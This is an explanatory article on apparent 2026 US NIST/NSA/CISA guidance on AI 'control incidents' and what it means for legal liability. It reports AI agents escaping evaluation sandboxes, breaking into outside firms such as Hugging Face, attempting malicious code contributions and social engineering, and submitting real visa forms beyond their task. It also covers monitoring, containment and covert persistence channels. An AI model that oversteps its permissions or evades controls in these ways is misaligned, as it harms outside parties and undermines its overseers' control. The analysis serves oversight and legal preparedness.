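# The October 2026 US guidance on AI control incidents: what it means for legal duties and liability

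## What did NIST, NSA and CISA publish in October 2026?

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its surroundings through tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and works with some autonomy towards a goal someone has set. Companies that build or use agents do not have to follow the practices, but a voluntary document can still matter when a court decides whether a company took enough care, and separate laws require some developers to report some AI incidents. The wording is therefore important, especially on which events count as incidents and which organisations the agencies were addressing.

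NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and writes technical standards and guidelines. The new document is structured around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk, and SP 800-61r3, its guide to responding to security incidents. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity products and services. CISA calls itself the nation's cyber defense agency, and its mission includes protecting critical infrastructure. Two specialist units, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, wrote the document with CISA.

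In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document is version 1.0, numbered PP-26-4396, and marked TLP:CLEAR, which means recipients can share it without restriction. The agencies expect to revise their ideas. They write in the introduction that new technical solutions will keep changing how organisations carry out the practices.

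The agencies use "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean what most people call AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's "now-preferred term". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so a reader who assumes that meaning will underestimate how many systems the Key Practices cover. The agencies define an SI agent as a system that takes in information, interacts with an environment and acts on its own in pursuit of a specified goal. It typically consists of a generative model and software that gives the model tools. A commercial assistant that books travel fits this description.

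The agencies' definition depends on who gave the instruction and which of the operator's rules the action broke. It does not refer to a machine with a will of its own, which is what the press's word "rogue" suggests. Townsend (2026) used the word within days, in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, and in Japan 三村 (2026), in *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表*, wrote of agents running out of control. By December an opinion piece, Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, was presenting the document as a safety "playbook" that leaves victims exposed.

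### The test incidents of summer 2026

Developers test new models for hacking ability in closed computing environments, often called sandboxes. In the summer of 2026 a number of these tests went wrong. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped their sandboxes and hacked real organisations and websites.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into its systems. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 26 August postmortem and a disclosure from the Hugging Face side that the intrusion spread across internal clusters and exposed credentials. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations run on third parties' infrastructure. According to news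 reports that Johnson links to, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies, and a Meta model breached one outside firm during security testing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project and a social engineering campaign to win a project maintainer's approval. This case differs from the previous ones because, as Bhushan stresses, no agent had to escape from anything. The environment worked as its builders had designed it, but the agents could do more than they were authorized to do. Any definition of an incident that required a breakout would exclude this case.

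Nobody has a reliable count of such events. Johnson writes that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. The guess is probably so wide because the companies monitored their own tests poorly. Cybersecurity experts told the same publication that the test environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring, and the Key Practices address both.

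The White House's AI Action Plan had directed NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that the standards, frameworks and practices of incident response teams would cover AI. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The opening slides, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), used "AI" throughout, before the term changed to "SI".

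Those slides divided the field into two classes. In the first, which the presenters called "AI under attack", someone targets the AI system by poisoning its training data, stealing the model or planting instructions in what it reads. In the second, misuse or malfunction, the AI system's development, use or failure causes harm. This class ranged from criminals who use a model to help make a bioweapon to chatbots that flatter users into delusion. NIST planned separate work on each class. The Key Practices cover a carefully defined part of the second.

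### What counts as a control incident

The central term is "SI control incident", or control incident for short. It means an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures of the operator, the party running the agent. These must be ones that define the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it. They can be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can break a rule that the operator never wrote down. The event may occur during development, evaluation or use.

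The test does not require harm to outsiders. An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory has caused a control incident even if no system outside the laboratory is affected. By contrast, the May slides' working definition of a malfunction incident required that the AI system had caused harm. The agencies also dropped much of what the slides had included. A criminal who uses a model for a crime has directed it, so the model's actions are not uninstructed. A chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned, but in most settings it has not compromised any of its operator's controls.

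The guidance sets no threshold for "significant". The agencies write that incidents range in severity, with factors such as the actions the agent took and the effect on internal or external systems, and they list "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work. For now, each organisation has to decide for itself what counts as significant. "Implicit" policies raise a different difficulty, because an operator may describe them more generously or more strictly after an incident than it would have before.

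In its press release of 20 October, NSA describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The sealed-laboratory case might not count under that wording, which also refers to the user's intent rather than the operator's rules. Where the two differ, the definition in the Key Practices deserves more weight, because all three agencies endorsed it and evidently drafted it to be precise.

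The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. In a first footnote, they give two examples of what this excludes: prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately built or altered to behave in a hidden way when a particular trigger appears. Actions that result from either count as instructed by the attacker, and the agencies do not treat them as the "primary cause" of a control incident. The word "primary" seems to leave room for mixed cases, in which an attacker prompts an agent to act and the agent then does something further that the attacker never directed.

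A second footnote distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which also appears in a federal statute, covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, as well as violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The agencies say that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or some information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, the models were the source and those systems were the target.

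A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity entirely. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery without authority or open communications with outside parties. Most companies already have a procedure for cybersecurity incidents, which often provides for involving lawyers, insurers and regulators. A company that relies on that procedure alone may have no plan for a control incident in which no data leaked and no system failed.

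A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The agencies include near-misses because these events can reveal gaps in controls before anyone is harmed. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is also common in negligence law.

Three short cases show how the definition works. In the first, a company has an agent check suppliers' invoices, and the agent pays one without being told to. The second footnote lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples, so this is a control incident if the payment is significant. The company need not have written "do not pay" anywhere if the limits of the task implied it. It is less clear whether the payment is also a cybersecurity incident. No information system has obviously lost its integrity or availability, but the payment could meet the second half of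 the cybersecurity incident definition if it breached the company's acceptable use policy.

If an outsider hides a line of text in one of the invoices, and the agent treats it as an order and sends the outsider customer records, the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. It falls outside the definition of a control incident because an adversarial source directed the action. The customers' loss is the same as if the agent had sent the records unprompted. But the company cannot classify the event until it finds out where the order came from, which it may not know in the first hours of an investigation.

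In the last case, a tester sets a permission wrongly, and an agent under evaluation uses the gap, without being instructed to, to enter another firm's server. This is a control incident and not only human error, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". The other firm has also suffered a cybersecurity incident. If the tester had noticed the gap before the agent used it, the episode would probably have been a near-miss.

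### The ten practices

The agencies sort the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They say organisations should consult and implement the practices continuously throughout an incident, so the stages need not be completed in order. For example, a developer need not finish its recovery before it warns a firm whose systems an agent has entered.

Preparation has two practices. Practice 1, "Design and Implement Technical Controls", has ten recommendations, many of them familiar to security engineers. An agent should have only the access its task requires. Its network traffic should go to approved destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway, and the organisation should be able to block or terminate the agent quickly. Other recommendations are more specific to AI. Organisations should restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's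 weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model unobserved.

A few of the ten items are obviously relevant to legal questions. Item 1.3 calls for instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and its restrictions. Such instructions would later be good evidence of what the operator did and did not direct, which determines whether conduct was "uninstructed". Item 1.6 calls for a control policy with intended responses to defined scenarios, so a company that adopts one will have recorded in advance what it meant to do. Under item 1.8, organisations should design their security expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer that has read this item will find it hard to claim that such an event was unexpected.

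Under Practice 2, "Build Organizational and Personnel Response Readiness", organisations should run drills, set up channels for affected third parties to send them reports, and establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. The agencies add that whether some practices apply may depend on how severe an incident is. Until common scores exist, each company therefore writes the scale it will later use to judge how much of the document applies to its own incident. A less cautious company could set a higher threshold for severity than a cautious one and still say it had followed the practice.

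Item 2.4 covers partnership with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that the auditors would assess companies' controls and monitoring for agent tests, and that people disagree about who should do this. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not hire established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The disagreement matters for evidence because an audit will carry less weight in a dispute if the other side can question the auditor's independence or experience.

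The detection stage includes practice 3, "Monitor for Unexpected Activity", and practice 4, "Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity". Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they were testing, because there was so much data. Johnson reads the guidance as a caution against this reliance, and quotes item 1.9, under which humans as well as AI systems should "red-team" the controls, meaning attack them on purpose to find weak points.

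In the response stage, practice 5 is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". To find the cause of an incident, engineers need records of what the agent did. Regulators and injured parties may also want these records, and a company that keeps none will struggle to show whether anyone instructed the agent to act as it did. 三村 also lists log preservation among the main points for corporate response teams. Practice 6 is "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". Johnson describes the related advice as a call for "shut down policies", which set out in advance when a company should take a model or a test offline.

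Recovery has a single practice, number 7, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". The organisation should confirm that its containment holds, and improve it, before agent activity resumes. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after staff have informed them of the relevant risks. This is good governance, but it also means that senior people will have known of the risks when they decided, which an opponent could use against the company in court.

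The last three practices, "Coordinate with Affected Parties" (8), "Notify Government" (9) and "Share Information Publicly" (10), make up the reporting stage. Under practice 8 the developer contacts outsiders affected by an incident, whereas the reporting channels in practice 2 let outsiders alert the developer. Hugging Face is a clear example of an affected party, since it suffered the intrusion despite having no part in OpenAI's evaluation.

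Practices 9 and 10 correspond roughly to the distinction between incident reporting and information sharing presented at the May workshop. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning. Practice 9 belongs with incident reporting, while Practice 10 is closer to information sharing but goes beyond it, because a public disclosure also reaches competitors, journalists and potential claimants. Both practices are voluntary, so neither obliges a company to disclose anything. Any duty to report comes from another source, such as California's SB 53, which has its own definition of a reportable event.

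### Whom the agencies addressed

The agencies wrote the Key Practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents "on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision". A long-horizon task takes many steps over an extended period, so an agent can do a lot of work before a person checks it. The introduction refers to the "frontier SI industry", meaning the companies with the most advanced models. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are especially relevant to models that are not yet deployed and to models with reduced safeguards. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. Johnson therefore treats the Key Practices as the most detailed guidance the federal government has produced on securing test environments.

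The guidance has only one sentence on deployers, the organisations that use agents in their own work or products. It says the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". "Such SI agents" refers to highly capable agents working on long tasks with little supervision, so a business with a simple customer-service bot is probably not covered. "May" is also weak, and the agencies do not specify which practices apply to deployers, or when. Some of the practices fit deployers poorly. For example, a company that rents access to a model usually cannot control the channels through which someone might copy the model's weights.

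Other passages suggest a wider readership. The definition of a control incident extends to the "use" of agents. NSA goes much further in its press release, where it states that the authoring agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations that use SI to adopt and implement the practices. It singles out network defenders in the AI and cybersecurity industries and those who protect national security systems across the Department of War and its contractors. A deployer can quote the audience statement to argue that the practices were never meant for it, and someone injured by its agent can quote the press release in reply. The audience statement is the better guide to what the agencies intended when they drafted the text, since it is part of that text and the press release came four days later.

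NIST regards the division of labour between developers and deployers as unfinished. On 2 November 2026 it announced Internal Report 8621, which records the views of participants in the May workshop. The areas for future work in the announcement include clarifying "coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users", updating SP 800-61, creating resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and doing more on evidence collection and information sharing.

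## How did lawyers read it, and was it the first guidance of its kind?

Lawyers appear to have written little about the Key Practices by name in the seven weeks after the agencies released them. A November 2026 analysis in the National Law Review called them the first government effort to guide designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents. That claim is too broad, because CISA, the NSA and allied agencies had issued guidance on those risks on 1 May 2026. The May date matters because a company facing a dispute over the summer's incidents would want to argue that no government body had yet offered advice when they happened.

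The intended readership probably explains some of the lawyers' silence. Law firms write alerts for the companies they advise, and far more of those companies use agents than train them. The May guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, was for users, and law firms did write about it. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) came out on 28 May, and Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* covers the same document. The Key Practices also set no deadline and carry no penalty, so lawyers had little to warn clients about on the day of release.

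### Commentary from before the document

The intrusion into Hugging Face became public in July 2026, almost three months before the Key Practices appeared. Lawyers' commentary on the intrusion from those months shows which precautions they already considered sensible and which laws they thought applied, but it is not an interpretation of the Key Practices.

Law360, in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, predicted that the OpenAI incident would lead more people to expect companies that use advanced agents to take reasonable protective measures, because cyber incidents carried out by agents would come to seem foreseeable. These companies were not the agencies' main audience.

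In *Thought for the week* on 5 October, Brian Hengesbaugh, who chairs the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, discussed what those measures might be. He relayed an argument from *Forbes* that companies should treat an agent as a "privileged user", security engineers' term for an account with unusual powers, such as an administrator's. An agent that can reach a company's email, code repository or financial system effectively has an identity there. If it can also run code or change settings, the company must manage its authority as it would an administrator's. Eleven days later, the agencies recommended much the same thing in item 1.1, which limits an agent's access to what its task requires. A company that gave an agent excessive access in the autumn of 2026 would therefore find it hard to say that the Key Practices had introduced an unfamiliar idea.

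The legal effect of an agent's actions was less settled. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, Washington managing director of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, argued in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece of 2 October, that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach so far. The distinction makes sense because consumer protection law can often reach a company's unfair practice without proof that anyone meant harm. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is largely about people who intentionally access computers without authority, and a prosecutor would struggle to say whose intention counts when nobody instructed the agent.

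Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a narrow view of developers' responsibility only two years earlier. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the law on unfair practices requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive stretched the agency's authority. But that argument depends on another person misusing the tool. In a control incident, by definition, nobody has directed the agent to do what it did, so Ferguson's objection is much weaker because the developer or deployer has no other wrongdoer to blame.

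### Commentary since 16 October

The legal commentary published after the release is mostly about investigations, politics and gaps in liability. It is relevant to the Key Practices because it describes the conditions under which companies will decide whether to follow them.

James Dempsey, a lecturer at UC Berkeley's law school, wrote *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* five days after the release. He says much of the response to the summer's incidents "may be churn", but he expects some of it to have an effect. His first examples come from the states. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face incident and wrote that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena for documents on 20 August.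 California's, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September that referred to "incidents" in the plural.

All of these steps came before the Key Practices, so state officials did not need federal guidance to open an inquiry. Investigators could still use the guidance as a list of questions to ask about access limits, monitoring and retained evidence.

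Congress is another source of pressure. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients on 17 November to expect hearings, document requests and subpoenas from the new Democratic majorities. The firm thinks Congress will ask developers and deployers how they test models before release, decide what to use them for and monitor them afterwards. It advises companies to use the weeks before the new Congress sits to review their past dealings with government and check their procedures for keeping documents and responding to inquiries.

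WilmerHale also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Any commitment should match what the company is telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, as well as its obligations under state and local law. This advice is more cautious than that of the NSA, which urged wide adoption in its press release. A company can follow both if it treats adopting practices and announcing them as separate decisions. For example, a developer can restrict its agents' network access without saying publicly that it "follows the Key Practices". That statement would cover all ten practices and invite a comparison with the developer's records.

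NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, one of the units behind the Key Practices, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In the same alert, WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the center's mission has changed, whether turnover in its leadership and staff has affected its capacity and independence, and how staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA. If the agencies lack the people to finish the Key Practices, companies and courts may be working with version 1.0 for a long time.

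By December the discussion had turned to who would be responsible for harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in legal liability remain for agentic AI, especially for model developers. A day later Parnes made his complaint about victims directly against the agencies' document, though in an opinion piece about security on a technology site. Matt Nealon, of the law firm Marshall Gerstein, starts *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* with the Hugging Face intrusion and the unclear guidance courts have given on liability in such cases. He recommends that companies updating their trade secret protections closely examine what their agents have permission to do and what technically limits them.

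The gaps Rossini identifies can coexist with the broad reach that Zweifel-Keegan sees in consumer protection law. A state attorney general may be able to investigate a developer under a consumer statute while a company whose servers an agent entered still has no clear route to compensation. The Justice Department also stressed existing law in a nine-page memo issued on 3 December, saying that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but reminding companies that it would prosecute misconduct. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department expects rigorous internal controls that let companies find problems quickly and fix them.

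These writers broadly agree that companies should act now, using controls they already understand, rather than wait for a statute about agents. They differ more on which companies should be concerned. Rossini concentrates on developers, Law360 and Hengesbaugh on companies that use agents, and WilmerHale on both. The agencies' intended audience is closest to Rossini's, which may be why so much of the practical legal advice parallels the Key Practices without depending on them.

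### Testing the claim to be first

The National Law Review's claim concerns government guidance for designers and deployers on the risks of agentic AI. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* fits that description. CISA and the NSA published it with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, as Reed Smith notes. In an earlier article, the National Law Review had counted more than 100 recommended practices in the May guidance, which it grouped under themes that include designing, developing, deploying and operating agents securely. Two of the three agencies behind the Key Practices had therefore advised designers and deployers more than five months earlier.

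The May guidance, however, is mainly for organisations that use AI agents, such as a company that links a purchasing agent to an accounting agent. The typical reader of the Key Practices is a laboratory testing whether a new model can break into a server. When the NSA announced the May guidance, it encouraged organisations that use agentic AI services, including those in the defence sector, to review it and adopt its mitigations. According to Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own language model, tools, permissions, memory and data sources. Such agents might edit files or fill in forms.

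The two documents also differ in the events they cover. The National Law Review lists privilege compromise, scope creep, identity spoofing and agent impersonation among the risks in the May guidance. If an attacker's program poses as a trusted accounting agent and persuades the purchasing agent to release a payment, the May guidance covers it, but the October definition of a control incident excludes it. Both documents are relevant to scope creep, such as the purchasing agent negotiating contracts that nobody asked it to negotiate.

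Earlier guidance had also partly covered incident response. The May guidance's measures for deploying agents securely include updating incident response and risk assessment procedures. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI providers, developers and adopters could voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. The playbook is mainly about sharing information on threats to AI systems, whereas the Key Practices address harm that starts with the AI system.

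NIST had already drafted a guide to applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). In a separate article on that draft, the National Law Review reports that NIST urged organisations to keep inventories of their models, agents, access keys and permissions, and to include key suppliers in incident planning. NIST also urged them to map how data moves through their AI systems so that they can enforce boundaries and spot anomalies. These steps would help anyone investigating a control incident, since an organisation that does not know which agents it runs cannot easily find the one responsible. But the draft treats agents as one kind of asset among many and does not focus on what to do when one exceeds its instructions. In early 2026 NIST also began work on standards for AI agents, but such a project gives companies little to follow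 until it produces a standard.

Japan's AI Safety Institute had published a framework for AI incident response by January 2026. It is based on the premise that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need better ways to detect them as well as prevent them. The institute found that existing frameworks, including NIST's SP 800-61, do not adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or with "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than necessary. The framework therefore assesses systems on observability (whether people can see what the AI is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). According to its summary, the framework's intended readers include senior managers and response teams at organisations that deploy and operate AI, and it is not a list of best practices.

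| Document | Main readers | Subject | Events or risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook, January 2025 | AI providers, developers and adopters | Voluntary information sharing | Cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI |
| Japanese framework, by January 2026 | Organisations that deploy and operate AI | Detecting and containing AI incidents | AI incidents, including uncontrollable behaviour |
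| *Careful Adoption*, May 2026 | Organisations that use agentic AI services | Secure design, development, deployment and operation of agents | Risks such as privilege compromise, scope creep and identity spoofing |
| Key Practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Preparing for, handling and reporting incidents | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls |

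Researchers had described a similar class of event before any of the 2026 documents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, covers emergencies in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The agencies set a much lower threshold, since a control incident need not affect any outsider.

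The Key Practices appear to be the first US federal guidance devoted to incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and the first to address developers' training and testing as the main setting. The claim is limited to guidance devoted to these incidents because the May guidance touched on both incident response and scope creep, and to US federal guidance because of the Japanese framework. NIST, NSA and CISA write that the practices "explicitly draw from and build on existing cybersecurity best practices", and they cite earlier work on secure development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run.

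The difference between the two claims matters in a dispute about the summer of 2026. A company that deployed agents in July could not say that the government had offered no advice on their risks, because the May guidance was about two months old. A developer whose model escaped from a test has a better argument, because detailed federal advice on test environments did not come until October. But that argument is limited, because access restrictions and network monitoring were ordinary security measures long before either document.

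Johnson's description in CyberScoop, the "most detailed" federal guidance on securing sandboxes, is safer. It allows for earlier guidance, and specifying sandboxes keeps the May document's much longer list of practices out of the comparison. The content supports him. Under item 1.2, developers should where possible use infrastructure for a single test and then discard it, and they should limit communication between agents to intended channels. Under item 1.4, they should look for places where an agent could leave something that outlasts the test. Johnson explains that agents could use these to leave notes and collaborate in secret. Item 1.9 allows AI systems to attack the controls as a trial only where actions beyond the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. However, his description covers only the security of the tests. It leaves out the later practices on handling evidence, warning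 affected parties and notifying government, which are more plausibly new.

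## What does "voluntary" mean in law, and how much federal pressure stands behind it?

Ignoring the Key Practices does not by itself break federal law. NIST, NSA and CISA call them voluntary in the document's opening sentence and again where they describe its audience. The agencies phrased individual items as commands, such as "Limit SI agent network access" and "Abide by good engineering practices", but that wording does not make them binding. An agency can create a legal duty only by using a power that Congress has given it, and it usually has to follow a set procedure to do so.

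### Statutes, regulations and guidance

Congress passes laws called statutes, many of which authorise an agency to write regulations that supply the detail and bind people as the statute does. Under the usual procedure, set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them and issues a final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation has the "force and effect of law" only if Congress granted the power to make it and the agency followed the procedure Congress required.

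Agencies may skip public comment for interpretive rules, in which they explain what they think an existing law means, and for general statements of policy, in which they announce how they intend to use a power they already hold. Lawyers call both guidance, and neither has the force of law. The Key Practices are technical advice, which an agency can give without any power over the people it advises. They hardly fit either category of guidance, because they don't interpret a statute or announce a plan to enforce one.

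Congress set up NIST to do research and develop standards, but gave it no general power to regulate private companies. The Secretary of Commerce can make some NIST standards compulsory, but only for federal agencies' own information systems. Of the other two agencies, CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies and the NSA's director can do so for national security systems, but neither has a general power to tell a private AI developer how to run its tests.

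In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents. More than four years later, the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA had meanwhile added detail to its incident reporting form, but operators have no duty to report under the Act until the final rule takes effect. The Key Practices are even further from being binding, because Congress has passed no statute on control incidents for an agency to implement.

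A company that disregards the Key Practices therefore faces no fine or enforcement order under them. An injured outsider also cannot sue solely because the company breached them, and would need another basis for the claim, such as negligence. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that only Congress can create a private right to sue under federal law, so the agencies could not have created one even in a binding regulation.

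A developer that objects to the practices has little basis for challenging them in court, because courts generally review only final agency decisions that have legal consequences. That would change if officials began to treat the practices as mandatory. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside guidance on air pollution permits because the Environmental Protection Agency had made it binding in practice without first seeking public comment.

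### Guidance and state law

Under the Constitution, federal statutes and valid regulations override conflicting state law, but federal advice does not. A developer therefore cannot avoid California's reporting statute on the ground that three federal agencies made notification voluntary.

*Fellner v. Tri-Union Seafoods* (2008) is a close parallel. A woman who said years of eating canned tuna had given her mercury poisoning sued the seller under New Jersey law for failing to warn her. The seller argued that the claim conflicted with the Food and Drug Administration's approach to mercury in fish, which the agency had set out in consumer advice and in a letter to California's attorney general. The appeals court let the case proceed because neither the advice nor the letter had the legal force to override state law.

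A presidential order does not have that force by itself either. WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a special team to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Commerce Department to study whether it could withhold rural broadband money from states with unfavourable laws. The administration would not need lawsuits or funding threats if it could cancel state laws by order.

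State legislators can, however, give federal guidance some legal effect. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative way for developers to meet the state's reporting duty, if the office finds the document's reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. State law would then require a developer that chose the federal route to comply with the document, even if it was voluntary under federal law.

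### How NIST documents become binding

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, who could choose whether to use it. In May 2017 President Trump ordered the heads of federal agencies to use it, which he could do because agencies are part of the executive branch. The order created a duty for agencies without NIST having to change the framework's text, but it did not oblige private companies to adopt the framework.

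NIST's SP 800-171 became binding through government purchasing. It sets security requirements for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive government data that isn't classified, such as Social Security numbers or details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Defense Department wrote the standard into its contracts. A company that wants work involving such data has to meet the standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

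Other agencies may soon do the same. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that a rule proposed in June would apply SP 800-171 to many more contractors, and that procurement lawyers thought it could be final as early as the end of 2026. The effort dates back to a 2010 executive order. An earlier draft gave contractors eight hours to report an incident and also covered suspected incidents. The June version allows 72 hours, and the Aerospace Industries Association has asked for 30 days. Companies had no comparable formal way to contest the Key Practices, although many took part in NIST's May workshop.

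Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a contract to get paid can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf. Starks writes that the government has increasingly used the Act since 2022 against contractors with poor cybersecurity. A NIST document that began as advice can therefore lead to heavier liability than many regulations do, once a contract requires compliance with it.

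| NIST document | What made it binding | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework, 2014 | Executive order, 2017 | Federal agencies |
| SP 800-171, 2015 | Defense Department contract clauses | Defence contractors that handle controlled information |
| SP 800-171, wider use | Contracting rule proposed in June 2026, not final in October | Would bind contractors of most other agencies that handle such information |
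| Key Practices, 2026 | Nothing so far | Nobody |

No president, agency or legislature appears to have taken any of these steps for the Key Practices. Defence contracts are probably the quickest way to make the practices binding, since the agencies singled out the defence industrial base when they urged adoption, and its members already work under security clauses. A department could also negotiate the practices into a contract with one developer, without waiting for a general rule. The existing clauses already cover some control incidents. If an AI agent copied controlled defence data out of a contractor's network, the contractor would probably have to report it even if it had not adopted the Key Practices.

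NIST could also reach federal agencies less conspicuously, through its planned update of SP 800-61, the incident response guide. White House budget office policy already requires agencies to apply NIST's guidelines to their ordinary information systems. If the revised guide covered control incidents, agencies that use AI agents would have to take account of them and might pass the requirements on to their suppliers.

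### The task force's demand

In October 2026 White House officials were using much stronger language than the Key Practices do. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA had no part in the project.

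The task force's first action followed a disclosure by Anthropic. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

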